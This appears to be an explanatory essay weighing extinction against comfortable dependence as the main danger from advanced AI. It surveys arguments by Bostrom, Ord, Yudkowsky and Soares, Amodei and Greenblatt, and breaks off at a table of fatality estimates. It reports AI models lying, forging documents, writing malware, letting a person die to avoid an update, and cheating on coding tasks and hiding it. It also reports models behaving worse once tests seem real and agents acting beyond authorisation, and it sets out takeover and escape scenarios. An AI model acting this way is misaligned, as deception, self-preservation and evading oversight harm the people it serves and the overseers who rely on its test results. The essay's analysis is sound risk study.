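# Extinction or comfortable dependence: which is the main danger from advanced AI?

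## The two dangers and what "main" can mean

Researchers, company leaders and governments warn of several different disasters from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of the warnings concern superintelligence, meaning an AI system or group of systems far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some researchers expect that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Others expect AI to make people richer and healthier, but fear that it will also leave them dependent on machines or machine owners they can no longer overrule. The disagreement matters in practice because a law or research programme that guards against one danger may do little about the other.

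Two short futures show how far apart the fears are.

In one scenario, a company trains an AI system that turns out to have goals nobody chose. The system copies itself beyond the company's reach and gains control of laboratories and weapons. It treats people as an obstacle, and a few years later everyone is dead.

In the other, nobody dies early. A woman born in 2060 has a good flat, excellent medical care and entertainment that fits her taste exactly. She votes every four years, but AI systems draft the laws, run the ministries and manage the firms, and no party has members who could do that work. If she and all her neighbours wanted to change society's course, they would have no way to do it.

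Extinction means that every human being dies. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to shape what happens to them and to their society, as has happened to the woman born in 2060. It is permanent if nobody can undo it. She lives in comfortable dependence, a form of disempowerment in which people are materially well off but rely on AI systems or their owners and can neither replace nor overrule them.

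### Outcomes and causes

Extinction and comfortable dependence are outcomes, and naming an outcome doesn't explain how it would come about. That requires a threat model, which is an explicit account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with what result.

One cause that comes up often in the literature on AI is misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and would reject. An AI takeover occurs if such systems seize effectively all power against human wishes. People might survive a takeover, so it is a step in a threat model rather than a final outcome. Another cause is power concentration, in which a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. In that case, the AI may do exactly what the group tells it to.

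The remaining cause is competition, which doesn't require anyone to plot. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems. The share price plummets because the systems had the better business strategy. The board gives way, and its rivals learn the same lesson. Disempowerment is gradual when it happens this way, through many separate decisions to replace people with AI rather than through a seizure of power. Deskilling can speed this up. People lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work for them, and then they cannot easily take the work back.

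As the table shows, rogue machines could kill or enslave people, and so could greedy owners.

| Outcome | Misaligned AI | A human group | Competition without a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A superintelligence takes over and removes people as an obstacle | A cult uses AI to design a virus and releases it | AI-run economies stop supplying what people need to live |
| Disempowerment in hardship | A superintelligence takes over and leaves people alive but poor | A regime uses AI to rule the world permanently by force | Firms and states cut spending on people whose work they no longer need |
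| Comfortable dependence | A superintelligence takes over and keeps people well | The owners of AI provide for everyone and answer to nobody | Voters and managers pick the better machine each time, until nobody can do without it |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom already sorted the dangers this way in *Existential Risks* (2002). He listed badly programmed superintelligence twice. In one entry, its makers tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the other, it takes over and pursues its faulty goals in a world that may still hold a little of what people value. He listed separately a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, and evolutionary competition that erodes human values without anyone intending it.

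A society can also move from one row of the table to another. People who cannot overrule their providers cannot make them keep providing, so comfortable dependence might turn into hardship or worse. 80,000 Hours allows for this when it lists human extinction as the extreme case of a disempowerment that began with ordinary business decisions.

### The concept of existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Writers on AI often use the phrase as a grander word for extinction. It never had that meaning. In the paper that introduced the idea, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He then divided the outcomes into four classes:

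- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a society of people with technologically enhanced minds, bodies and lifespans.
- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arises, but it realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
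- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have all but vanished.

Bostrom's example of a crunch was Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly healthy and content, so a form of comfortable dependence has been in the literature from the start. He objected that a stable world government of that type might permanently end humanity's development. This differs from the objection that Huxley's citizens are not free, which would apply even if technology kept advancing. Bostrom also thought crunches much less probable than bangs, while he gave shrieks a "substantial probability".

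In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) simplified the classification. An existential catastrophe, in his account, destroys humanity's long-term potential by locking the world into a bad set of futures. Lock-in means that an arrangement becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it. Ord distinguished between a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but has little or no value.

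Ord divided these lasting dystopias by asking how many of the people in them want them. The entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises the division:

- In an undesired dystopia nobody wants the arrangement, but it persists because no individual can afford to leave it. The entry borrows an extreme illustration from the essayist Scott Alexander. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system and all of them keep it going.
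- In an enforced dystopia some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- In a desired dystopia most people want the arrangement. Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes Ord's examples, among them worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds where people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

Comfortable dependence can fit any of the three descriptions. The woman born in 2060 may love her life. She and everyone she knows may instead resent how they live but be unable to leave an economy that runs on AI. Or she may live under owners who like things as they are and can keep them that way.

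A desired dystopia could be hard to detect. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that it need not involve a sudden rise in deaths or any economic damage, and that possibly nobody living through it would recognise it as a catastrophe.

That does not make every dependent society an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis would reserve the term for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential, and 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions of disempowerment "could look like a utopia". How much a well-kept but dependent life is worth is an ethical question that the definitions do not settle.

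It can also be hard to know whether a catastrophe is permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers a definition on which an event qualifies if it in fact destroys a large share of the value of humanity's future. If a regime with powerful AI took over the world, nobody alive at the time could be certain that the takeover met this definition, because the regime might still fall. Greaves finds the definition reasonable despite this uncertainty. She moves on to definitions that use expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability, for a different reason, which is that the first definition may count too much. Helping somebody across a road would qualify if, by a chain of events nobody could foresee, it led to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. Extinction would certainly be permanent, but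 the woman born in 2060 could not be sure that her society's loss of control was, because her great-grandchildren might find a way to take it back.

### Four senses of "main danger"

A person who calls one danger "the main one" may mean that it is the most likely, the worst if it happens, the soonest, or the one most worth an extra hour of work. A danger that fits one of these meanings may not fit the others.

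Likelihood seems the most straightforward of the four, but the estimates are only as clear as the outcome they refer to. Ord's figure of 10% for AI this century is a case in point. He explained it in a podcast interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *#72*. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century at about 50%. If they do, he gave humanity an 80% chance of coming through the transition still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance that it does not:

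0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

So the 10% is the chance of losing control of the future "in a negative way", which includes both extinction and futures in which people live on without power. The episode's list of topics wrongly describes it as Ord's estimate of AI causing human extinction.

Which danger is worst depends on values as well as facts. Most people would rank extinction worst, and on some views it is worst by a vast margin. Greaves explains that if the goodness of a future is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction loses an enormous amount, because it prevents all the lives that would have followed. She adds that the implications of those missing lives are less clear on a "person-affecting" view, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people. People who give very strong priority to reducing suffering may not consider early extinction bad at all, but many of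 them would still consider a permanent and oppressive world regime a catastrophe.

A danger can be near because the harm will arrive soon or because the last chance to prevent it will pass soon. Convergence Analysis reports that Ord used the point of no return when he estimated risks with delayed effects. The distinction matters for dependence because its harms might take generations to appear, while the decisions that make it irreversible could be made within a few years. Bostrom made a similar point about slow evolutionary competition, which he said could prove difficult or impossible to halt once it is under way.

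Whether a danger deserves an extra hour of work depends on its size, how much an hour can achieve, and how many people are already working on it. An hour may be better spent on a smaller, neglected danger than on a large one that nobody knows how to reduce.

80,000 Hours lists different kinds of reasons why someone might not prioritize gradual disempowerment, and establishing one does not settle the others. If advanced AI systems will help people through the problem, it is less likely to end badly. If the resulting future would be nearly as good as the alternatives, the outcome is less bad. If there are no good solutions, the problem may be both likely and bad but still not worth working on.

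#### Example: the same facts and different dangers

Suppose Ruth and Marek agree on every fact about AI. Both put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5%, with most of that risk in the next 20 years, and the chance of permanent comfortable dependence by the end of the century at 30%. Ruth says dependence is the main danger because it is six times as likely. Marek says extinction is because it is worse and would come sooner. So far they are answering different questions, because they mean different things by "main".

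Suppose they both ask which danger takes away more value on average. Both treat extinction as the loss of all value, so its average loss is 5% × 1 = 5%. Ruth thinks a dependent future loses half the value of a free one, which gives 30% × 0.5 = 15%. Marek thinks it loses a tenth, which gives 30% × 0.1 = 3%. They still disagree about which danger is greater, and no further fact about AI would resolve this.

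Suppose that both also believe a thousand hours of work would lower the chance of extinction by ten in a million, but the chance of dependence by only one in a million, because nobody has much idea how to prevent dependence. Even by Ruth's values, the work on extinction saves twenty times as much. She can call dependence the main danger and spend her career on extinction without contradicting herself.

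## The argument that superintelligence would take over and kill everyone

The best-known case for extinction is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would take over the world and that nobody would survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president.

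They do not claim certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might still save the friend, but that is no reason to drink the poison. They still consider extinction overwhelmingly more likely than any other result of rushing ahead.

The argument is older than the book. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out and assessed a version with six premises. His conclusion concerned existential catastrophe in general, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue specifically for extinction. Their reasoning has five main steps:

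1. Developers grow AI systems by training and do not design them part by part.
2. Training does not fix what a system comes to want.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. People would not survive its use of the planet.

In this argument, an AI "wants" an outcome if it steers towards it, whether or not it experiences anything. A chess program wants to win in this sense because it steers towards checkmate.

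### How developers grow an AI system

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions and can look for the line that causes a fault. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mainly of billions of numbers, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict the next word, and measures how far the prediction was from the actual word. Then, in a procedure called gradient descent, the computer calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each number would have reduced the error, and shifts the number slightly in that direction. After a vast number of repetitions, the model writes fluently, although nobody has written rules for doing so. In later rounds of training, developers adjust the numbers again to favour answers that human raters or automatic tests score highly.

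The book calls this "Grown, Not Crafted", and even prominent critics of its conclusion accept the description. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the process "more akin to 'growing' something than 'building' it". He is more hopeful than the book about what researchers can learn by looking inside a finished model. Anthropic's researchers can identify tens of millions of "features", patterns of activity that correspond to ideas people understand, and can activate chosen ones to change how a model behaves. This gives them substantial but incomplete knowledge of how a model works, and Amodei treats it as one safeguard among several.

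### What a system comes to want

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It paints the barn, so the training looks like a success, but the AI may have acquired a preference for bright colours, for smooth movements of its arm, or for approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would produce a red barn during training, yet they would lead to very different behaviour in an AI with far more power and options.

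Their main evidence that this happens is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it produced people who liked sex, among many other drives. For most of prehistory, liking sex had the same result as wanting to pass on genes would have had. Then people invented birth control, and birth rates fell sharply. Soares says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that taste similarly evolved to guide people to nourishing food, but people now use their intelligence to make junk food.

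The comparison with evolution shows that a training process can miss its target, but not that AI training must. A sceptical blogger who reviewed the book points out that evolution has no foresight and never tried to prevent birth control, whereas developers try to anticipate new situations and train for good conduct in many of them. Evolution also rewarded organisms for reproducing, not for caring about reproduction, while developers can directly penalise any sign of hostility towards people.

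The other obvious evidence is today's models, which at first seem to count against the book. They usually understand what a user means, even when part of it is unsaid, and most are polite and helpful. *Alignment will happen by default* bases an objection on this. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) On the older theory, intensive training would make systems value things that people do not. Developers have trained models more and more intensively, and the models have become much smarter, but they remain "really nice and somewhat naive".

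Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, that understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. Their example is chatbots that feed the delusions of users in a mental health crisis during long conversations, even though the same chatbots correctly answer, when asked, that this is harmful. They also argue that friendly talk is weak evidence of friendly goals, because developers trained the models to talk that way, and a model can play a character, such as a sea captain, without becoming that character.

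They therefore look at how models behave under unusual pressure:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4, from 2025, lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malicious software in tests. In the final version such extreme behaviour was rare, though still more common than in earlier models.
- Anthropic placed ten models in an invented scenario in which they could let a person die to avoid an update. Nine of them did so, or at least acted out the decision.
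- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on difficult programming tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.

People dispute how much these cases prove, because Anthropic's researchers invented the situations in the most dramatic ones. The sceptical blogger cites Google DeepMind researchers who attributed such behaviour to the models being confused about what they were supposed to do. Amodei defends the experiments by arguing that real training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. In one experiment with Anthropic's real training environments, researchers told Claude not to cheat but left it able to. Claude cheated, and then behaved in other ways as though it were a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments.

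That result supports the claim that training has effects nobody planned, but developers also found this effect and removed it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn that findings about today's models may not carry over to a superintelligence. If so, the bad behaviour they cite is a weak guide to the future, as is the models' good behaviour.

Some developers have admitted that they don't know how to control a superintelligence. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 statement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who were then researchers at OpenAI. They wrote that existing methods rely on people supervising the AI, that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that the methods would therefore not scale to superintelligence.

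### Why unwanted goals would lead to a struggle for power

A system with odd preferences might still be harmless. The book's reason for expecting it to turn against people is that power is useful for many different goals, which researchers call instrumental convergence. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and one whose goal is to make paperclips needs metal and energy. Neither can finish if somebody switches it off.

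Human beings are a possible counterexample to this premise. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists the objection that, if the argument were right, all capable humans would be dangerously power-seeking. Most people want things that money and influence would help them get, but very few try to conquer the world, because their goals are limited and they care about how they reach them. A defender can answer that no individual human could expect such an attempt to succeed, and that a system with many drives needs only one without a natural stopping point to keep seeking power.

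Amodei criticises this part of the argument. As he describes it, the pessimists expect an AI trained on thousands of varied tasks to learn that gaining power helps with all of them, and then to seek power in the world. He says they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his experience building AI systems, neat stories about how a model will generalise from its training often turn out wrong.

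He also identifies a hidden assumption that an AI pursues a single, narrow goal and works out everything else from it. Anthropic's research suggests that models are messier than this. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and picks up a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas". Later training seems mostly to select among these personas, and can also teach the model how to go about a task. Such a model might infer that seizing a data centre would help it finish a piece of software, and still just write the software, because training has shaped it to work that way.

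The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei does not engage with the pessimists' actual arguments. Other readers answered that power is useful whatever the personality of the latest Claude, as markets and wars show. They expect an AI that never gathers resources or overcomes opposition to be too weak for the hardest tasks. Even if one company builds a restrained system, another can build a stronger one without the restraint.

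The central disagreement is whether a system can do the most difficult work mainly through trained habits, or must plan relentlessly towards a goal. Present models fit Amodei's description better, but that may change because developers are working to make them pursue longer and more ambitious tasks.

Amodei still accepts what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimists' view. He argues that AI models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours will be persistent and some destructive. In a powerful enough system, such behaviour could threaten everyone, and the argument doesn't depend on predicting how. A model might copy the rebellious machines in the science fiction it has read. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for what it does to animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players. In these examples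 the AI sets out to kill people, whereas in the book's account their deaths are a by-product of some other project.

### Who would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to the Aztecs facing guns, or cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. The losing side in such a war is weaker, and it also can't prepare because it doesn't know what is possible. They expect a superintelligence to invent technology that would surprise people in the same way.

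The AI systems might not need to be that clever. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* considers AIs that are individually no better than skilled humans but exist in huge and growing numbers. It compares them to a population as large as ours, highly skilled and living on another planet, that tries to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Amodei uses a similar image, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with perhaps 50 million inhabitants who think much faster than people do. He believes it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. His view on this step is close to that of the writers he criticises.

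A superintelligence could act in the physical world without having a body. Amodei notes that it could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the design of new robots. It could also act through people, who already do a great deal of work for others they have never met. He also does not trust friendly AI systems to restrain hostile ones. Companies train their models in similar ways, so the models might all fail in similar ways. An attacker may also have the advantage over a defender.

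These arguments are not conclusive. The sceptical blogger points out that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have conquered the world by thinking alone, and that the civilisations that overran others also had armies and the means to run experiments. A weapon capable of killing everyone might require experiments too large to hide, or might not be physically possible at a reasonable cost. The blogger still puts the chance that a superintelligence could kill or disempower everyone at 80%, up from 70% before learning that a powerful model could probably run on a personal computer, which would make copies hard to find and switch off.

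### Whether failures would give warning

Many weaker AI systems would come before one that could defeat humanity. Progress in AI has been rapid but continuous, so it seems likely that weaker systems with similar faults would misbehave first and people would react. The blogger expects a failed takeover, or a scheme that kills many people, before any AI could succeed, and thinks at least one such disaster would be larger than Chernobyl. After that accident, people shut down nuclear power plants even though their risk was very low. The blogger gives a 60% chance that people would shut down dangerous AI in time.

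Yudkowsky and Soares agree that there may be warnings, but doubt that people would learn the right lesson. A disaster that leaves survivors able to respond would almost have to come from an AI much less capable than a superintelligence. If terrorists used AI to develop a biological weapon, for example, the leading companies might argue for restrictions on everyone else while continuing their own work. Governments similarly did little to tighten laboratory safety after COVID-19.

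The worry is also technical, because every test of a weak AI is only an approximate test of a strong one, and if the first real trial fails, there might not be another. Steven Adler's review of the book compares this problem with landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can test the craft on Earth for years, but they can only approximate the conditions it will meet in the Martian atmosphere. The Mars Polar Lander cost more than a hundred million dollars and appears to have crashed because its designers hadn't anticipated those conditions perfectly.

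Correcting each fault as it appears could even hide the danger. In the Astral Codex Ten parable *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a captive admits to his keeper that he is thinking about getting free. The keeper beats him with a club and announces that there is no problem, because he has now trained the captive not to want that. The captive has evidently only learned to keep quiet.

Something like this could already affect safety tests. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it treated the test as real, it behaved worse. So the argument from continuous progress is sound in that there will probably be warnings, but a clean test result is only weak evidence of safety.

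In 2026 several AI laboratories reported that their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had acted beyond what their developers had authorised. People who accept the book's argument take this as evidence that training does not control what a system pursues. Its critics say these are the early, survivable failures they predicted, which give developers a chance to correct course.

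### Why people would not survive

The AI in the book kills people in the course of taking resources, not out of hatred. As Yudkowsky once put it, "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". A system trying to get as much of something as possible would use the Earth's minerals, land and energy, including the energy stored in living things. If it covered the planet with factories and power plants, people would die much as frogs do when a developer drains a marsh.

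According to the book's online resources, a superintelligence would not need to keep people to work, trade or invent, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and it could always replace them with something better. A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly might spare them, since it would give up little by doing so, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it unlikely to care even that much. Some people who expect a takeover disagree with them on this point.

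### Multiplying the steps

If disaster requires several things to go wrong, even a person who finds each of them likely may find the whole story unlikely. The sceptical blogger uses this as the main objection to the book's confidence. With five stages, each 90% likely to go wrong, the chance that all of them do is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or 59%. At 80% each it falls to about 33%. The blogger's own numbers are much lower. They use a slightly different list of stages, with each estimate assuming that the earlier safeguards have already failed:

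| What would have to happen | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to make them safe | 30% | 27% |
| Further alignment research fails too | 30% | 8.1% |
| People do not shut AI down after near misses | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

The 2.6% includes futures in which people survive without power, so by these estimates the chance of extinction alone would be lower. The blogger estimates a higher chance, about 8%, that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way, such as through people's use of it. The blogger still considers 2.6% appalling and thinks a reader is more likely to die this way than in a car accident.

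The usual reply is that the stages are not independent. If ordinary training failed to make a superintelligence safe, that would suggest alignment is harder than optimists had thought, and further research would be more likely to fail too. If the chance of that second failure were 80% instead of 30%, with nothing else changed, the blogger's total would rise from 2.6% to about 7%.

A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Somebody gives each of five stages an even chance of going wrong. If the stages are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But suppose that the person is really unsure about one underlying fact, which is whether advanced AI is hard or easy to control, and thinks both equally likely. If it is hard, each stage goes wrong 90% of the time. If it is easy, each goes wrong 10% of the time. Each stage considered alone still has an even chance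 of going wrong, but the chance that all five do is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

or about 30%, more than nine times as high.

The blogger's estimates are meant to allow for this, since each assumes that the earlier stages have gone wrong. It is doubtful that anyone can make such estimates well, because it means imagining a world in which their own expectations have already failed several times. But the reply does not justify the book's near-certainty, because the chance that all the stages go wrong cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, however closely they depend on each other. To be 95% confident of extinction, someone must be at least 95% confident of every step, including that people will build superintelligence and that they will fail to respond to warnings.

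Confidence that high is hard to justify. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, concludes in its review that the book's central thesis remains unproven. It says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

### Why they call for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. They argue that it doesn't matter whether a careful company or a careless one builds it first, because neither knows how to control it. They want governments to act together because they think a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere. Supporters of a halt have drafted an international agreement that would ban research leading towards superintelligence and set up ways to check compliance. They concede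 that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and that new methods of building AI could make it less effective.

People who accept only part of the argument tend to favour responses other than a ban. The sceptical blogger worries that presenting the choice as a ban or certain death would discourage alignment research and other work that could lower the risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposed starting with laws that require AI companies to disclose how they test their systems and what they find, then adding stricter rules if the evidence of danger grew stronger.

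A halt would mean giving up, or at least postponing, whatever a superintelligence might do for medicine and prosperity. The book devotes little of its argument to these benefits, although its final chapters consider which of them people imagine could outweigh the risk. If the book's premises are right, nobody can count on the benefits, because an AI that could cure every disease could also take over, and nobody can determine what it wants. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless endorse the idea of building superhuman minds one day.

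Abundance matters far more to someone who fears comfortable dependence, because it leads people to rely on the machines. A halt on superintelligence could prevent the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, but it would leave existing AI systems in use, and firms and governments could keep handing more of their work over to them.

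## How many people would die in an AI takeover

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about everything up to the takeover, whether everyone then dies still depends on what the AI systems do with eight billion people who can no longer stop them. Several researchers who consider a takeover a serious danger doubt that it would end in extinction.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the most detailed estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025). He guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would, on average, kill about half of the people alive. He calls his work "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. The numbers are still useful because he gives a reason for most of them, so readers who disagree can see which ones to change.

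Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. He defines death more broadly than usual. If an AI rewired people's brains so that they adored it, he would count them as dead because they would have become entirely different people. He would also count people as dead if an AI uploaded them (copied their minds into a computer) against their will, unless they would accept this after thinking it over. He would count people who agreed to be uploaded as alive.

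### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considers an AI that does not care about people. Such an AI could kill everyone by using up the Earth's resources, as the book describes, or by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. It might also kill people because they could build another superintelligence, and killing them would be easier than guarding against them forever.

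Soares compares people with horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. The remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having people around might keep them alive, but Soares says nobody knows how to build one.

Greenblatt accepts that a completely indifferent AI with all the power would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Its factories and power plants might, for example, release enough heat to boil the oceans. He disagrees with Soares about how likely complete indifference is, which matters because even slight concern for people might save them.

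### The cost of sparing people

An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would eventually want other galaxies. The universe is expanding, so the longer it waits to set out, the more galaxies move beyond its reach. Sparing people would reduce its resources mainly by delaying it, because it would have to build shelters and move everyone into them before its industry made the Earth's surface uninhabitable. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He estimates that sparing people would reduce the resources that AI systems eventually control by well under a billionth.

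A simplified calculation shows why the share is so small. Suppose that the galaxies within reach slip away at a steady rate over ten billion years. A delay of one year then loses

1 ÷ 10,000,000,000

of them, or a tenth of a billionth, and a delay of one month loses about a twelfth of that.

Leaving the Earth in its present condition would take more resources than building shelters, so survivors could end up living in shelters on a planet with no oceans. Greenblatt thinks leaving the Earth as it is would still take less than a billionth of the available resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

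Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in a 2023 reply to Soares. He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, as human preferences are, and sees no good reason to be confident that it would care nothing for the civilisation that made it.

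MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that an AI wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because the loss would be small. An AI that enclosed the Sun but left a gap for the Earth would give up about 0.000000045% of the sunlight. The paper compares this to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion and won't send you $77, the same share of his wealth.

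The comparison shows that an AI might not help people even if doing so took few of its resources, but not that it would refuse, because a man with $170 billion surely spends more than $77 on things he cares about only a little. Christiano and Greenblatt need an AI to care at least a little about people, and they can't show that it would just by pointing out how few resources helping would take.

### Whether a tiny motive would be enough

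Greenblatt estimates a roughly 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care about people for their own sake, or they might keep people alive as a form of trade. An AI might expect to meet aliens who care about other civilisations and would reward it if humans were still alive. It might also reason that distant beings it can never contact would treat its own interests better if it kept people alive, an idea philosophers call acausal trade.

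In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later put the chance that the AIs themselves care enough to keep humans alive at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so at about 75%, provided that they respond to such reasons and that no other being offers more for a different outcome. His optimism therefore depends heavily on trade with beings that may not exist.

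Soares finds both sources doubtful. He thinks making a superintelligence care even slightly about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. A weak preference about people would probably be distorted, and the AI could satisfy it better with something other than the people who already exist. As for trade, he expects an AI selling humans to aliens would usually store copies of them first, and most people would call that death.

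Another critic questions what it means to care slightly. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with people to an identical world without them, and still choose an extra galaxy over saving everyone. Greenblatt replies that he means a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, even when that share is enormous in absolute terms. He points out that most people would not kill everyone on Earth, or wipe out an alien species, to gain another galaxy. Humans show that minds can care in this way, but they are one example, and nobody has observed how a superintelligence makes such choices.

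Even a real willingness to pay might not save people. Greenblatt names several exceptions, which he gives a combined chance of about 20%:

- The AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay matters a great deal to it.
- Several AIs might be racing each other. If one of them stopped for a month to build shelters, a rival could use that month to double its factories and take most of what was left.
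- The AI might simply never get round to it, as people and organisations often fail to act on very small priorities.

A race between AIs is a serious problem for the argument that they would spare humans because it would require little sacrifice. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a delay of a few days, but a single AI could lose everything to its rivals. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

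Greenblatt multiplies the chance of a small motive by the chance that it would be enough:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70%, then raises it a little for two reasons. He gives a 30% chance that the AIs care enough about people to spend over a thousandth of their resources on keeping them alive, which would overcome many of the exceptions. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

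The result depends almost entirely on the first guess. One reader replied to Redwood Research that the reasoning was sound but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 12.5% lowers the product from 68% to 10%. The chance that expansion would kill most people would then be about 90%.

### Deaths in the struggle for power

People might also die because killing them helps the AIs gain or keep power. A weak motive to spare them would make little difference here, because sparing them would risk defeat and not just a short delay. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people than stronger ones, since human resistance is a greater threat to a weak AI. Failed takeover attempts could be deadly too. If there were many rogue AIs in different situations, one of them might benefit from releasing a pandemic even if most would not.

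Greenblatt expects less killing mainly because human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* object that coup leaders want a country to rule and other countries to trade with, while an AI might need neither. Greenblatt answers that massacres rarely help anyone seize power and could provoke a stronger response. An AI that built up control slowly might never need a massacre. One commenter suggests that an AI could use forged messages to start a nuclear war. Greenblatt thinks even a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

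The coup comparison is the weaker part of Greenblatt's case, because an AI with its own robots could do without a population, which almost no dictator could. But this objection only removes a reason for the AI to spare people. Whether mass killing would help it win depends on how strong it already is. He guesses that this struggle would kill about 25% of people on average and have a 5% chance of killing everyone, if industrial expansion had not already done so.

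Greenblatt thinks it much less likely that an AI would actively want people dead. Humans feature so heavily in AI training that a system might develop a strange preference about them that it could satisfy only by killing them or changing them beyond recognition. But he expects an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific.

### Adding the routes together

| Route to death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
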